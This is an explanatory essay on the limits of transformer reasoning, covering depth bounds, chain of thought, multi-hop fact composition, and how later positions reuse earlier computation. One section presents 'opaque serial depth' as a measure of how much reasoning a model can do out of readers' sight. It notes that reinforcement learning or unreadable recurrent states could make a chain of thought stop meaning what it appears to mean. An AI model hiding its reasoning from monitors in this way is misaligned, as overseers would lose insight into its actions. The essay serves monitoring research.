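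They also show how to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. The model first finds all pairs of points joined by a path of at most one step, then at most two, four, eight and so on. At each doubling, it checks for each pair whether some third point links two shorter paths. This takes 2 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n points, so 32 layers can handle 128 points. But the construction also needs n³ filler tokens to hold the intermediate results, about 2.1 million for 128 points, and some of its attention heads have no causal mask. We can therefore infer little from it about what a 32-layer language model can do with a graph in its prompt.

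To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on A₅, the 60 shuffles of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. This task is as hard as the one with all 120 shuffles. They measured the length n up to which the best model of each size reached at least 95% accuracy, and fitted two curves, where d is the number of layers and w is the width:

d = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8 (width 512, 6 to 24 layers)

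n = 7.2 · log₂ w − 41.7 (6 layers, width 128 to 1,024)

Doubling the length took about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. Doubling the width let the model handle only about seven more tokens. If these trends continued to 1,024 tokens, a model of width 512 would need 32 layers, while a model with six layers would need a width of about 2¹⁴⁸. This agrees with a theorem in the same paper that a model of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ unless its width grows faster than any power of n. The width trend is based on only four widths, so its exact slope is uncertain.

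### What trained models learn instead of a running state

Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with inputs of 100 tokens. For every automaton with a finite number of states, including the shuffles of five objects, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy, though individual runs were very unstable.

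The shortcuts were also brittle. A model that had learned the even-or-odd task did worse when the share of ones differed from the training data, and it failed on longer inputs. It probably counted the ones and then looked up whether the count was even, so it had not learned the answer for counts it had rarely seen. Recurrent networks did not have these problems. Transformers also reached perfect accuracy on longer inputs when they wrote down each state and had a bias toward recent tokens, which led them to learn the step-by-step solution.

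Li and colleagues tested models trained on series of 100 shuffles. They changed the first shuffle, restored the original internal vectors for the first t positions at one layer, and checked whether the original answer returned. The number of positions they had to restore should grow by one per layer if the model keeps a running state, and roughly double per layer if it combines the shuffles in a tree. They found the doubling in every model that had learned the task, and no evidence of a running state.

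The models learned one of two methods, and models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different ones. Some used the tree alone. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which takes only a few layers and halves the possible answers, and then used a tree for the rest. Models that used the tree alone generally did better on longer series.

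Later work is less encouraging about models with too few layers. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) mainly trained four-layer transformers. These gave exact answers for a short stretch at the start of the series, then typically tracked only the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the shuffles. For all 120 shuffles of five objects, that part is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which leaves 60 possible answers. The models' answers were spread almost evenly among those 60 and were right about 1.65% of the time, or roughly one time in 60. On A₅, which contains only the even shuffles, there is no such partial answer to track, and accuracy was no better than chance.

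Changing the order of the earlier shuffles barely affected these predictions. Even after five million updates on shuffles of four objects, the model still tracked the objects exactly for only nine steps. In theory, constant depth is enough for four objects, though the constant may well be more than four layers. Recurrent networks of a similar size also passed through partial solutions, but several went on to exact tracking. The circuit results are thus good at predicting how depth limits the best trained models, but much weaker at predicting what ordinary training produces.

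### The token as the only way back to the first layer

The last layer's output never enters a memory block, so it can reach later positions only through the generated token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this path as:

h(i, L) → probabilities → token at position i + 1 → h(i+1, 0)

Once "dog" is in the text, the model can apply all its layers again to a result that took all of them to compute.

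This path can carry very little information per token. Choosing one of 100,000 tokens conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. Google's Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token conveys at most 18 bits. Its internal vectors have 1,152 entries. At 16 bits per entry, one vector takes up 18,432 bits, or 1,024 times as much as the token. In the 27B model, whose vectors have 5,376 entries, the ratio is nearly 4,800.

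These ratios compare storage, and probably overstate the difference in useful content. A vector's last few bits are mostly rounding noise, and the tests of effective bandwidth suggest that models pass on much less than their vectors could hold. The 17 bits are also a maximum. If a program always picks the most probable token, the token contains no new information, because the earlier text already determines it. The model still gains a finished result at layer 0, which it would otherwise have to compute again.

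For some tasks, 17 bits are plenty. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, which takes 7 bits, so a model can write down the current order after each shuffle as a single token. Every new token then requires just one composition, however long the series is. Without written steps, a two-layer model that Tirosh and colleagues trained on such series handled only six shuffles and was no better than chance from 12 on, even with eight times the usual training. (Passing a richer state back to the first layer got the same two layers much further.)

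### What a longer chain of thought adds

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains the benefit in terms of serial steps. Without a chain of thought, a model's depth limits how many it can take, while T written tokens raise the possible number to T. How much this helps depends on how fast T grows with the length n of the input:

| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
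|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n | every finite automaton, including shuffles of five objects, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| unlimited | anything a computer can solve |

Most of these results come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The proofs that a model can do something construct one with hand-set weights. They assume that each head divides its attention evenly among the positions with the highest score, that a position doesn't read its own cell, and that a layer can rescale a selected part of the vector. The upper limits hold without the last two assumptions.

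The constructions simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol, overwrites it and moves one place at a time. A transformer can't overwrite its text, so each new token records one step instead: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To carry out the next step, the transformer has to find out which symbol is now under the head:

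1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the head's current place on the tape.
2. It looks for the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

All of this takes a fixed number of layers, so the transformer can simulate t steps of the machine with t tokens.

In the second row of the table, log n extra layers are enough for shuffles of five objects, but log n extra tokens are not (unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal). A shallow circuit can do without so few tokens by trying every chain the model could write. With two possible tokens per step, an input of length 1,024 allows ten written tokens and so only 1,024 different chains. The circuit can try them all in parallel, check whether the model would have written each token, and keep the one chain that passes. When the chain grows in proportion to n, the number of possible chains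 grows exponentially, and a circuit of polynomial size can't try them all.

An extra layer also updates the vectors at every position, while an extra token adds just one position. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that repeating a model's layers *n* times can do any deterministic computation that writing *n* tokens can. However, the developer has to build the repetition into the model, whereas any language model can write more tokens.

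The table says what some transformer can do with the right weights. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn the question around and ask what a model that already exists can do without its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For A₅, the ceiling at long lengths is 1/60, the same as guessing, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Three theorems follow, and they hold however the model was trained:

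- If something that doesn't depend on the chain's content replaces the chain, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.
- No shallow procedure can imitate the chain of a model that beats the ceiling. If the model is always right on A₅, the imitation's chains must differ from the real ones by at least 59/60, on a scale where 1 means that they never coincide.
- Once the chain is complete, a single forward pass is enough to read the answer from it.

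Small transformers that He and colleagues trained on A₅ behaved as predicted. They solved inputs of every length up to 128 when they wrote out the chain, but their accuracy fell to chance without it. Models trained to write fewer steps than the input had shuffles also failed.

Like the other circuit results, these theorems apply only to inputs that are long enough. By the construction above, a 32-layer model could work out 64 shuffles without writing anything. Nobody knows the limit for ordinary tasks. Erasing the chain of thought lowered open reasoning models' scores on math benchmarks by 52 to 82 percentage points. The models may have needed the chain, or they may have only learned to rely on it and could do without it if trained differently.

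### Measuring the steps between readable tokens

If long reasoning has to pass through written tokens, people can read those tokens to check what a model is doing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a model can do between them. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret.

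To calculate it, they treat the whole process of generating a text as one large circuit. Its gates work on ordinary numbers instead of bits, and each counts as one step. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one. Adding n numbers therefore takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on. (A majority gate in TC⁰ can have n inputs and still counts as one step, so the two measures of depth aren't interchangeable.)

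The user first marks the points in the circuit that count as interpretable, normally the input and output tokens. The algorithm then works backward from each marked point until it reaches another marked point. At every operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among its inputs. The result is the largest total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

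| Part | Operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), replace negative numbers with zero (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), replace negative numbers with zero (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The same method works for a real model, with far more operations. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four read the whole text of T tokens and have a depth of 151 + 2 · log₂ T each. Looking up the token at the start, the final rescaling and the output add another 48. The total is

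22 · 169 + 4 · (151 + 2 · log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T

For the longest text the 1B model accepts, 32,768 tokens, this comes to 4,490 steps. The same calculation gives 6,206 for the 4B model, 8,754 for the 12B model and 11,662 for the 27B model. Text length has little effect on the total, since doubling it adds only 8 steps for the 1B model.

These numbers are upper bounds. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is practically impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a circuit they know, and another circuit might need far fewer. A model with a bound of 4,490 also doesn't necessarily reason in anywhere near 4,490 steps, because most of the counted steps are parts of sums and rescalings.

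Comparisons between models are risky for the same reason. The researchers also wrote software that calculates a bound automatically, typically about 28% higher than one worked out by hand. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but the first model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while the second had 48 layers and a text of up to 128,000 tokens. For the newer Gemma 4 models, the order is reversed, with a bound of 21,235 for the 26B mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the ordinary 31B model.

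The differences between architectures are more informative, because they are so much larger. With L layers, vectors of D numbers and T tokens, the bounds grow as follows:

| Design | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D |
| Transformer that feeds its last vector back as the next input for C steps | C · L · (log T + log D) |
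| Text diffusion with readable intermediate texts | the depth of one pass |
| Model with a lasting memory that nobody can read | no limit |

In a recurrent network, the chain can run along the whole text, so the bound contains T instead of log T. Feeding unreadable vectors back into the model multiplies the depth of a full pass by the number of steps. With 1,000 such steps, the bound for a model like Gemma 3 1B would rise from 4,490 to roughly 4.5 million.

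A model's calculated depth depends on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests: whether a person or another model can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, and whether training directly pushed its content to resemble human writing. Ordinary chains of thought do well on the second test, but reinforcement learning also rewards tokens just for helping to reach the right answer, and much more reinforcement learning could make the chain harder to read. If a model's tokens stopped meaning what they appear to mean, its depth would have to be calculated as in the third row of the table, even if its architecture stayed the same.

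### DiffusionGemma, with and without a readable bottleneck

Google's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model adapted from the 26B Gemma 4 model. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token at a time. Each step passes to the next the current tokens and one additional vector per position. That vector is an average of the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns them.

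Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth both ways:

| Model | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can interpret what passes between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so a more typical figure is about a third of the highest. Both ratios compare one upper bound with another, so the true ratios could be different.

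To find out which case applies, Engels and colleagues restricted the additional vectors to information about either the eight most probable tokens at each position or the tokens with a probability above 3%. Under either restriction, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, math and science. Most tokens above the 3% threshold were the token that ended up in that position, one that ended up nearby, or one with a similar meaning. Many of the top eight made no obvious sense, probably because the model often gave its first choice nearly all the probability, which made the other seven arbitrary.

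This is good evidence for the lower figure, since the model didn't need whatever else the vectors contained. The reasoning is still harder to follow than a chain of thought, because a reader can see that the model's guess changed from 8 to 7 between two steps, but not why. The result also depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which ties the vectors to the embeddings of actual tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, could make the vectors much harder to interpret.

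## Whether intermediate results arrive too late to be used

Models often fail on questions that take two steps, even though an opaque serial depth in the thousands leaves room for a lot of reasoning. For example, a model might be asked to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing out any reasoning. It needs to retrieve the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and the fact that his wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each retrieval a hop, and John Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, the bridge entity. A model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly and still fail on the combination.

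A possible reason, given the access rules, is that the later a result appears, the fewer layers the next position has left to use it. If a 32-layer model retrieves "John Lennon" in layer 8, 24 layers remain, but if the retrieval takes until layer 30, only two do. Which layers remain may also matter, because each layer has its own weights. If only layers 5 to 10 hold the fact about Lennon's wife, a position that reads "John Lennon" in layer 15 can't retrieve that fact, even though more than half the layers remain.

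The tree that speeds up a series of shuffles doesn't help here because "spouse of", unlike a shuffle, doesn't fit in one vector. It is a huge table spread over the weights, so the model has to find the person before it can look up the spouse. The model could also store "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" as a single fact, but that would be memorization.

### Both hops, position by position

With one token per word, "Imagine" is at position 6 and "is" at position 7. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, took the first close look at how large pretrained models handle such questions. They expected this route:

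1. In the early layers, position 6 retrieves "John Lennon".
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this result to position 7.
3. In later layers, position 7 retrieves "Yoko Ono".

"Hopping Too Late" tested six open-weight models on 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, the paper excluded questions that the model could answer without combining the two facts. For example, it excluded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also wrote "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". It then compared questions a model got right with questions it got wrong despite completing both single facts correctly.

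To find out what a vector contained, they used a method called Patchscopes. It inserts the vector into a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", in place of a final name. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector counts as containing him. This table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared, along with the results of a repair experiment described below:

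| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at "Imagine", right / wrong answers | Final answer at "is", right answers | Failures repaired at "Imagine" / "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% / 56% |
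| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% / 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared some layers before the answer, which appeared at the last position. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time. The blocking and decoding results together gave evidence in 71 to 97% of cases that information passed between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers.

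The evidence that failures come from lateness is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in the failed cases, but by at most three layers, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Even the latest average, layer 11.9 of 32, leaves 20 layers after it. If the bridge entity does appear too late, it is probably because the remaining layers lack the second fact.

The decoding found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 41 to 78% of cases. It also passes the vector through the model's layers again, which may complete work that the original pass left unfinished. This could be why it found the correct final answer at "is" in 33 to 65% of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly.

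### Repairing failures by back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with back-patching. They ran the model once and saved the vector at one position after a late layer. They then ran it again on the same prompt, put the saved vector into the same position at an earlier layer, and let the pass continue. Layers 5 to 10, for instance, could then process a vector that already contained "John Lennon".

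This repaired between about a third and two thirds of the failures (last column of the table). Moving the vector to one of the highest layers never helped, which makes sense because few layers remain after that.

A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each had one chance in 1,000 of succeeding by luck, and the pairs were independent, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. The pairs aren't independent, so the effect of luck is probably smaller. Still, the result shows only that a successful patch often exists. Using back-patching in practice would require choosing the right pair without knowing the answer, and Biran and colleagues say written reasoning would work far better.

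*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) adds a control that inserts the vector from a different prompt with a different answer. The researchers searched 78 pairs of layers and retested the best two. Moving the vector from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 7.7 percentage points in the first run, 2.8 in the second and about 8 in the third. Moving it from layer 19 to layer 10 gained 8.8 points in the second run but almost nothing in the other two. The control succeeded about 30% of the time. The paper concludes that effects this small do not reliably show where a model computes the second hop.

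*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes another reason back-patching might work, which is that it makes up for weak recall in the shallow layers. On this account, the model need not work through the hops in order. It might instead encode the combined relation, "spouse of the performer of", without first retrieving the person. In three of Biran and colleagues' models, the answer did appear at "is" before the bridge entity, on average. However, these averages cover different sets of questions, and position 7 can read the bridge entity from position 6 without keeping a decodable copy.

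### Facts learned separately

When a question uses real facts, it is hard to tell whether a model combined them or memorized the answer. Many texts mention Yoko Ono near "Imagine", and some may contain the full answer. Testing the model with parts of the question removed doesn't detect an answer that it memorized whole. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), memorization can explain most, but not all, of the success that earlier researchers measured on real-world questions.

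They avoided this by inventing the facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They created 693 such pairs and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the individual facts, in separate documents.

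The models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance without it. The two models whose loss could be calculated gave the right city no more probability than a random city from the test.

The order of the layers alone probably doesn't explain this result. If it were the only problem and facts were spread randomly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but accuracy remained at chance. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 didn't help either, because it learned to do this only for the training questions.

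Models did combine two new facts when both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with a real-world one. Across 17 small datasets, Llama 3 8B learned facts such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and then had to answer a question about that language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It got only about 65% right when asked about the real items directly, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where that was possible. Shortcuts can't explain this, because no text connected the fictional person with the answer.

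Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model has to use the bridge entity in two incompatible ways. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns a vector that makes it write "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the token "Hay". In a two-hop question, the vector for writing the name has to serve as the input for the next lookup. A chain of thought removes the mismatch, because the written name enters at the first layer as an ordinary token. But they were surprised that composition worked when only one of the two facts was natural, and they did not explain why.

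### What newer models can do

A dataset from around New Year 2026 uses natural facts but makes shortcuts less likely by connecting them through arbitrary numbers. For example, it asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The model must give the answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops, question only | Two hops, best setting | Three hops, question only | Three hops, best setting |
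|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | – | 9.7% | – | 3.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 did best when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question as filler tokens. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Missing knowledge doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.5's errors, since it answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the whole dataset when it could reason in writing. Opus 4 outperformed the newer Opus 4.5.

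Accuracy also depends on which facts are tested. With a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy with filler tokens rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the experimenter began the model's answer for it and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the service reporting it, and the experimenter put the chance that this greatly inflated the Gemini results at a little under 10%. This is less likely because answers were limited to 20 tokens and because Gemini 3 Pro failed on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

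Filler tokens add positions, but the longest chain from the question to the answer still passes through the same number of layers. If a shortage of layers were the only obstacle, they shouldn't help. They may help because more positions can attempt the same lookup in parallel, or because the model uses its layers less efficiently without them. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. In a second copy, even the first word can read the whole question, so useful work can begin in earlier layers. (Filler tokens also help on mathematics problems.)

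Models were better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain of the same length, as serial depth predicts, because a model can retrieve the separate facts in parallel. But the gap was smaller than the experimenter had expected, so retrieving many facts at once is also difficult.

Chains become much easier when the facts are in the prompt. Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop problem correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop problems, when given a lookup table for every hop and several copies of the problem. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) made the same comparison with recent open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Nvidia (Nemotron), with reasoning switched off. It tested each model only on chains of Wikidata facts that the model answered correctly when asked about them one at a time. The prompt version replaced the names with invented ones and mixed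 in 16 other chains.

| Where the facts are | Two hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|
| in the prompt, under invented names | 100% | 4–29% |
| in the model's weights | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| in both | – | 36–71% |

On questions with four or more hops, no model got more than 12% right from its weights alone. The questions were about popular people and works, whose combined facts are more likely to appear in training texts, so the higher two-hop scores don't necessarily mean that these models compose facts better than Opus 4. Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues listed the connections of a random graph with 50 to 60 points, the three models could almost always name a neighbor of a given point, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. The second task also requires ruling out shorter paths.

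When the links are in the prompt, the model can combine them in a tree, as it can with shuffles, so ten hops could take as few as four rounds. The causal mask hinders this if the links are in the wrong order, which may be one reason why repeating the tables helps.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 63% of the questions that required several lookups in the prompt, while GPT-6 Astra correctly answered all of them, including those that required ten lookups.

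Astra is also better at chains that rely on stored facts. An informal comparison gave Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 newly written prompts, at least 20 times each, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens. Astra was never worse. In one series, the last steps were to find the inventor after whom a capital's airport is named, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The experimenter then made the question longer by describing each starting point indirectly:

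| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

### Three explanations

According to Fortune (2026), Astra is a looped transformer, which applies some of its layers more than once. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the two models differ only modestly in depth, although Astra performs far better. A second pass through the same layers could help by giving a late result access to facts in early layers, as back-patching does. But Astra is also newer and was trained differently, so this comparison can't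 show how much of the improvement comes from looping.

Having too few layers does limit reasoning over long chains. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. A model with enough layers may therefore still not see enough examples to learn to use them. A lack of depth is unlikely to explain failures on two hops, since 8-layer models can learn to compose and 80-layer models often fail.

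**Facts in the wrong layers.** The best evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, who trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data contained every single fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. Call these the practiced facts. The researchers then tested new combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
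|---|---|---|
| practiced | practiced | perfect after long training |
| unpracticed | practiced | clear improvement, later in training |
| practiced | unpracticed | near chance |
| unpracticed | unpracticed | near chance |

Only the second fact had to be practiced. The model had found the bridge entity by layer 5, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. For single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only converted it into an output, which a nearly linear function could predict. Training on single facts had therefore never stored the facts in the upper layers.

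Two repairs support this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers further on unpracticed single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions. They also trained a looped version in which the bottom four and top four layers shared their weights, so the upper layers could use any fact that the lower layers had learned. This version succeeded on all four kinds of combination.

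These results may also explain what puzzled Balesni and colleagues. Their two invented facts correspond to the last row of the table. A new fact followed by a natural one resembles the second row, if the model had already used the natural fact in some composition during pretraining. The attempt to force facts into the right layers may have failed because the upper layers learned to retrieve the second fact from the lower layers' representation of the token "Hay" rather than from the vector that the first lookup produces. The second fact has to be in a late layer and also be retrievable from that vector.

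*Back Attention* (2025) addresses the same problem by letting lower layers read vectors from higher ones after a first pass, so that facts in lower layers can be used for the second hop. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) finds that in the looped Ouro models, the query, which determines what attention looks up, still needs an update in a later loop.

**Training that never required composition.** Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, the training data also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. With the best of nine formats for this added data, accuracy reached 76% on questions about these people that weren't in the later question-answering training. For everyone else, accuracy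 stayed at 1 to 2% in every format, though the best model got 82% of the single facts about them right.

Increasing model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters, which in this family means going from 12 to 36 layers, left two-hop accuracy for the remaining people at 1%. This is further evidence against the explanation that the models simply have too few layers.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to composition is necessary, but the successes they report may involve little composition. They suspect that the added data taught associations about particular people instead of a general method. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% even for the people in the two-hop statements. Those people also had no friends or enemies in common with the remaining people, so every question about the remaining people combined two unpracticed facts. Such combinations also fail in Zhang and colleagues'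 experiment.

The last two explanations are therefore closely related. Training on single facts does not require a model to store them where a second hop could use them, and training on composition helps mainly with the facts included in that training. In small models, this explains the failures better than a shortage of layers or the lack of a general ability to compose.

### An experiment to separate them

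To find out whether the same is true of large models, researchers could start from one model and one set of training texts, make one change at a time, and test combinations of facts that never occurred together. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | Too few layers | Facts in the wrong layers | No practice at composing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add layers | better | little change | little change |
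| Reuse the lower layers' weights in the upper layers, with the same total depth | little change | better | little change |
| Add two-hop questions about other facts | little change | little change | better |

Such an experiment would be expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on about the simplest two-hop task possible. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says which other people were born in the same years, and asks when one of these others was born. Only the largest transformers reached about 50% accuracy, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Smaller models would probably fail under all three changes, so the comparison would need several training runs of at least that scale.

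## Whether later positions use what earlier ones computed internally

When a model answers the question about "Imagine", position 7 can get "John Lennon" from position 6, even though the name appears nowhere in the text. People often talk as if this were impossible, and a model started afresh at each token with only the earlier text to work from. If that were so, a model asked why it chose a word ten tokens ago could only reread the conversation and guess, as a stranger would.

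The writer known as Janus, by contrast, argues that language models can, in principle, introspect on what they were doing when they read or wrote earlier tokens. The stored keys and values carry earlier internal states forward, and information can travel from one point in the network to another by an astronomical number of routes. Janus treats whether models actually do this as a separate question.

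### What the cache adds

The KV cache contains no information that the text doesn't already imply, because a program can delete the cache and recompute it from the tokens, apart from rounding differences. This is true even when the program picks tokens at random, because each token it picks becomes part of the text.

But the cache also saves later positions work. A multiplication table contains nothing beyond the rules of arithmetic, but it lets people look up products instead of calculating them. Similarly, position 2 can read a finished result about Fido instead of using its own layers to compute it. This is still true if the cache is deleted, because the program has to recompute the same results before position 2 can read them.

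Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the dependence on the past in a form that makes this clear:

prediction at position i = G(h(0), h(1), …, h(i−1), token i)

Here h(j) stands for all the internal vectors at position j. The formula omits the earlier tokens because they affect position i only through those vectors. Taken literally, the claim that a model can access its past only as text is therefore the opposite of how the architecture works. The claim could still be roughly true in practice. The first memory block holds little more than the tokens themselves, and a model might rely mostly on that block and recompute everything else at each position. We can only find out by experiment whether trained models do this.

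### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

It isn't obvious why a position would compute anything for the benefit of later ones. The loss at "Fido" depends only on how well the model predicts "is". But training adds up the losses at all positions, and the parameters used at position i affect the loss at every position j from i onward:

total gradient = sum over all i and all j ≥ i of (gradient of the loss at j with respect to the parameters as used at i)

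Through the terms with j > i, errors at later positions change what the network learns to compute at earlier ones. If the model gives "dog" too low a probability at position 2, training also adjusts what the network computes at position 0, because position 2 uses it.

These terms could lead to pre-caching, in which the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it is useless at the current one. Under the rival explanation, which Wu and colleagues call "breadcrumbs", the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to be the ones that help later.

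To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models by deleting all the terms with j > i. Position 2 can still read the vectors at position 0, but its errors no longer influence how the network learns to produce them. If myopic models do much worse than ordinary ones, pre-caching matters.

They first built a task that rewards it. Each position receives a random number x(n) and a flag. When the flag is off, the model should output x(n). With probability p the flag is on, and the right output is

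sin(10 · x(n−1)) + sin(10 · x(n−2)) + … + sin(10 · x(n−10))

The sine of a position's own number is never useful at that position. A two-layer model can compute it there anyway in layer 1, so that later positions only have to add up ten sines in layer 2. Otherwise, layer 2 has to compute all ten sines from the raw numbers in a single feed-forward step, which is much harder.

Ordinary models learned to compute sines in advance for later positions. For values of p between 0.01 and 1, their normalized loss ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, while that of myopic models ranged from 0.97 to 1.26. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. After layer 1, the vector at each position in the ordinary models contained the sine of that position's own number, but none of the earlier sines. This happened even at p = 0.01, where the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about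 90%.

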